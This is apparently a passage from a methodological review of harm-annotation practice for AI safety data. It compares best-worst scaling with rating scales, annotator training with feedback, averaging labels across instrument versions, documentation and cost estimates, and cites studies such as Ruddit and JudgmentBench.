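Warnings and small payments did little to keep people's standards steady in Levari and colleagues' colour experiments, so changing the task itself may be more promising. One way is to ask people which of several items is worst. A frame that makes all the items seem equally more harmful then doesn't change the answer, as is also true of preference data.

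Comparing every pair is impractical for large datasets, since 3,000 replies form about 4.5 million pairs. *Best-worst scaling* needs far fewer judgments. Annotators see four replies and pick the most and least harmful, which settles the order within five of the six pairs. A reply's score is the share of its judgments in which annotators picked it as most harmful minus the share in which they picked it as least harmful. If the chilli reply appears in 48 judgments, and annotators pick it as most harmful 12 times and least harmful 6 times, it scores 0.125 on a scale from −1 to 1.

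Hada, Sudhir and colleagues (2021), in *Ruddit*, used this method to score the offensiveness of 6,000 Reddit comments. Each comment appeared in eight sets of four, and six people judged each set. To measure reliability, the researchers repeatedly split the judgments into random halves and compared the results from each half. The correlation was 0.88 between scores and 0.86 between rankings. Scores from all the judgments would have a reliability of about 0.94, according to the standard formula 2r / (1 + r), where r is the correlation between scores.

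*Ruddit* had no comparison group using a rating scale, but Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared best-worst scaling with a rating scale directly. They had people judge how positive 3,207 words and short phrases were, with the same number of annotations for each method. Split-half reliability was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale. The gap was much wider for difficult phrases, such as positive phrases with a negation ("nothing wrong"), where reliability was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for the rating scale. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30% of the annotations that the rating scale needed. However, each best-worst annotation required people to read four terms and make two choices, and four Reddit comments take much longer to read than four short phrases.

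Recent trials mostly favour comparisons too, although none concerned harm. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), lawyers evaluated AI-written legal documents that the researchers had deliberately produced at three levels of quality. When the lawyers compared pairs of documents, their rankings had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order. When they scored each document against a list of criteria, the correlation was 0.150. Comparing also took less than half the time. The gap was smaller for individual judgments, which matched the intended order 67% of the time with comparisons and 54% with scoring. Scoring might have done better with different criteria.

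In a small test with eight raters, *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also found more agreement on comparisons than on direct ratings. The advantage is less consistent for model judges. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) reports that a scale built from five models' comparisons matched the order of human ratings 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points more often than direct scoring by a single model. Part of that gain came from using five models; when the same model did both tasks, the gain ranged from almost nothing to 4.2 points.

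These trials show that comparisons are often more repeatable, but none changed the wording of the question. Both halves of the *Ruddit* data came from people who had read the same definition of "offensive", so a bias in that definition would not have lowered the reliability. Hada and colleagues argue, plausibly but without testing it, that people who have become desensitised can still tell which of two comments is worse.

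Comparisons also can't show how many replies are harmful, because raters must pick a "most harmful" item even from a set of four harmless recipes. A filter needs a cut-off, and choosing one takes an absolute judgment, which is again sensitive to shifts that affect every item. The method therefore suits rankings, such as the one in *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a test of excessive flattery that used best-worst scaling to order examples of praise by intensity.

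### Practice with feedback

Many projects have annotators practise on *calibration items*, then discuss their answers or see the correct ones. The evidence that this helps comes mainly from before-and-after comparisons. In *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), annotators in Myanmar labelled posts in pairs, and their average agreement rose from 68.75% to 93% over four rounds. There was no control group, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from working in pairs. Later rounds may also have had easier posts, or less hate speech, which raises raw agreement by itself.

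Training annotators doesn't always lead to unusually high agreement. Annotators for *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) went through three rounds of training and reached an alpha of 0.56 for toxicity. The earlier datasets the paper lists had alphas between 0.46 and 0.64.

Annotators who work together may also develop an unwritten standard. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) describes a third round of annotation in which a newcomer joined two people from earlier rounds. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of items, while the other two found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The newcomer could simply have been unusual, but measuring agreement only between the two earlier annotators would not have shown how much the labels depended on them.

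No trial published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned harm annotators to receive feedback or not. Epping and colleagues' experiment with blood cells shows that feedback can strongly affect labels, and that the mix of practice items influences which way the labels shift. Feedback is a reasonable way to teach a written rule, but if the aim is to learn what people think, it may replace their opinions with the researcher's. Using test questions to exclude people carries the same risk. *Ruddit*, for example, discarded all the work of anyone who matched fewer than 70% of the researchers' own answers.

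### Using several versions and publishing them

Kern and colleagues found no clearly best layout, so they suggest collecting labels under several. This needn't require more ratings, since a project that planned to get ten ratings per reply can get five under each of two layouts.

The simplest way to combine the labels is to average them. The standard deviation of hate-speech prevalence across the five layouts was 2.7 points. If these were a random sample of reasonable layouts, the margin of error from the choice of layout would be about 5.3 points for an estimate from one layout and 2.4 points for the average of five. The layouts weren't a random sample, so the true margins could be larger.

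Averaging scores across versions can hide differences in how the replies rank. In the invented example where the chilli sandwich and the lock-picking tips rank in opposite orders under two versions, both replies would average 50 and look equally harmful, even though their scores differ within each version.

A statistical model can keep the versions separate by estimating a harm score for each item, a strictness for each annotator and a shift for each version. It can then predict the labels under whichever version the project chooses as its reference. Estimating a separate shift for every item takes many more labels, so a project may have to use one shift per kind of item. No published trial appears to have tested whether training on labels from several versions, averaged or modelled, produces a better safety filter or chatbot.

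Publishing the materials used to collect judgments lets other people check for a shift caused by priming or framing, though it doesn't reduce the shift. Kern and colleagues released their full tutorial and the individual labels, and suggest that poor documentation may explain why later researchers struggled to recreate two well-known image datasets. For model judges, Reiter and colleagues recommend reporting the exact model version, the prompt, the number of items presented at once, any request for confidence scores, the temperature (a setting that controls randomness) and the date. For human annotators, a useful record would include every screen, the order of the items, and an anonymous code linking each person's labels. Pandita and colleagues note that such codes are often missing, which makes it impossible to calculate the design effect.

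### The objection that no instrument is neutral

A critic could object that all of these methods compare one instrument with another, which gets nobody closer to the truth. Suppose annotators flag 30% of replies when asked about "harm" and 40% when asked about "any risk of injury". The average, 35%, measures neither harm nor risk of injury. Adding a second version of the risk question that also yields 40% would raise the average to 36.7%, so the result depends on which versions the researchers happened to write. Yang and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in comparing scores with pairwise judgments. Each method is itself a definition of quality, so neither can serve as the standard for judging the other.

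The objection is right about averages of different questions. But a project team can first state which question it is asking, for instance "Would following this advice make a physical injury more likely?" The definition of "injury" is part of that question, and the team should choose one instead of averaging several. The order of the buttons, the number of screens and the preceding reply are not part of the question, so if they change the labels, the team has found an error by its own standard, even without a neutral instrument for comparison. Averaging over button orders is then sensible, because no one cares about the answer for one particular order.

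The same distinction applies to information given to annotators. A note about a tweet's dialect is a deliberate correction if the goal is to learn how people who speak the dialect would understand the tweet, but a source of bias if the goal is to learn how a random reader would react.

Some features are harder to classify. Putting "hate speech" and "offensive language" on one screen may make annotators careless, or it may make them think about a distinction the project wants them to draw. Someone has to decide which, and others can challenge that decision only if the project publishes the question and the screens.

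Yang and colleagues' method also offers a partial workaround. A project could write several versions of a reply with increasing amounts of dangerous detail and check which instrument ranks them in the intended order. This works only for kinds of harm where people accept that order. More detail about a poison clearly makes a reply worse, but there is no similar way to make a joke about revenge slightly more harmful.

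### What it costs

The cost of a split-ballot test depends mostly on how long each rating takes. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), annotators spent an average of 35 minutes on 20 quotes, each with seven to nine possible labels. At that speed, the two-version test with 91 annotators per version would take about 265 hours, or roughly $4,000 at $15 an hour. If each rating is a simple yes/no question that takes 15 seconds, the same test takes 38 hours and costs about $570, plus platform fees. A large developer can easily afford this, but a small research group may not be able to. It could look only for larger shifts, since detecting a shift of ten points instead of five takes about a quarter as many annotators.

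Comparing items can take more or less time than judging them one at a time. Yang and colleagues' lawyers saved time because comparing two documents was quicker than checking one against a long list. For *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts spent about 7 hours rating paintings one at a time and 108 hours comparing them in pairs. A typical comparison took 21 to 28 seconds and a typical rating took 12 to 46, so the extra time came mainly from the number of pairs.

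Language models could make early tests cheaper by simulating respondents. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compared simulated and real answers to survey questions. Across questions, the model's average answers correlated with people's at 0.71, while two random halves of the human sample correlated at 0.98. Training the model on earlier surveys didn't help (0.69 and 0.64). It is easier to predict which questions get high answers than how a new wording will change those answers, and Reiter and colleagues found that a change of layout can affect people and models in opposite directions. A simulation might reveal a confusing question before a pilot, but a project that uses human labels still has to measure these effects in people.
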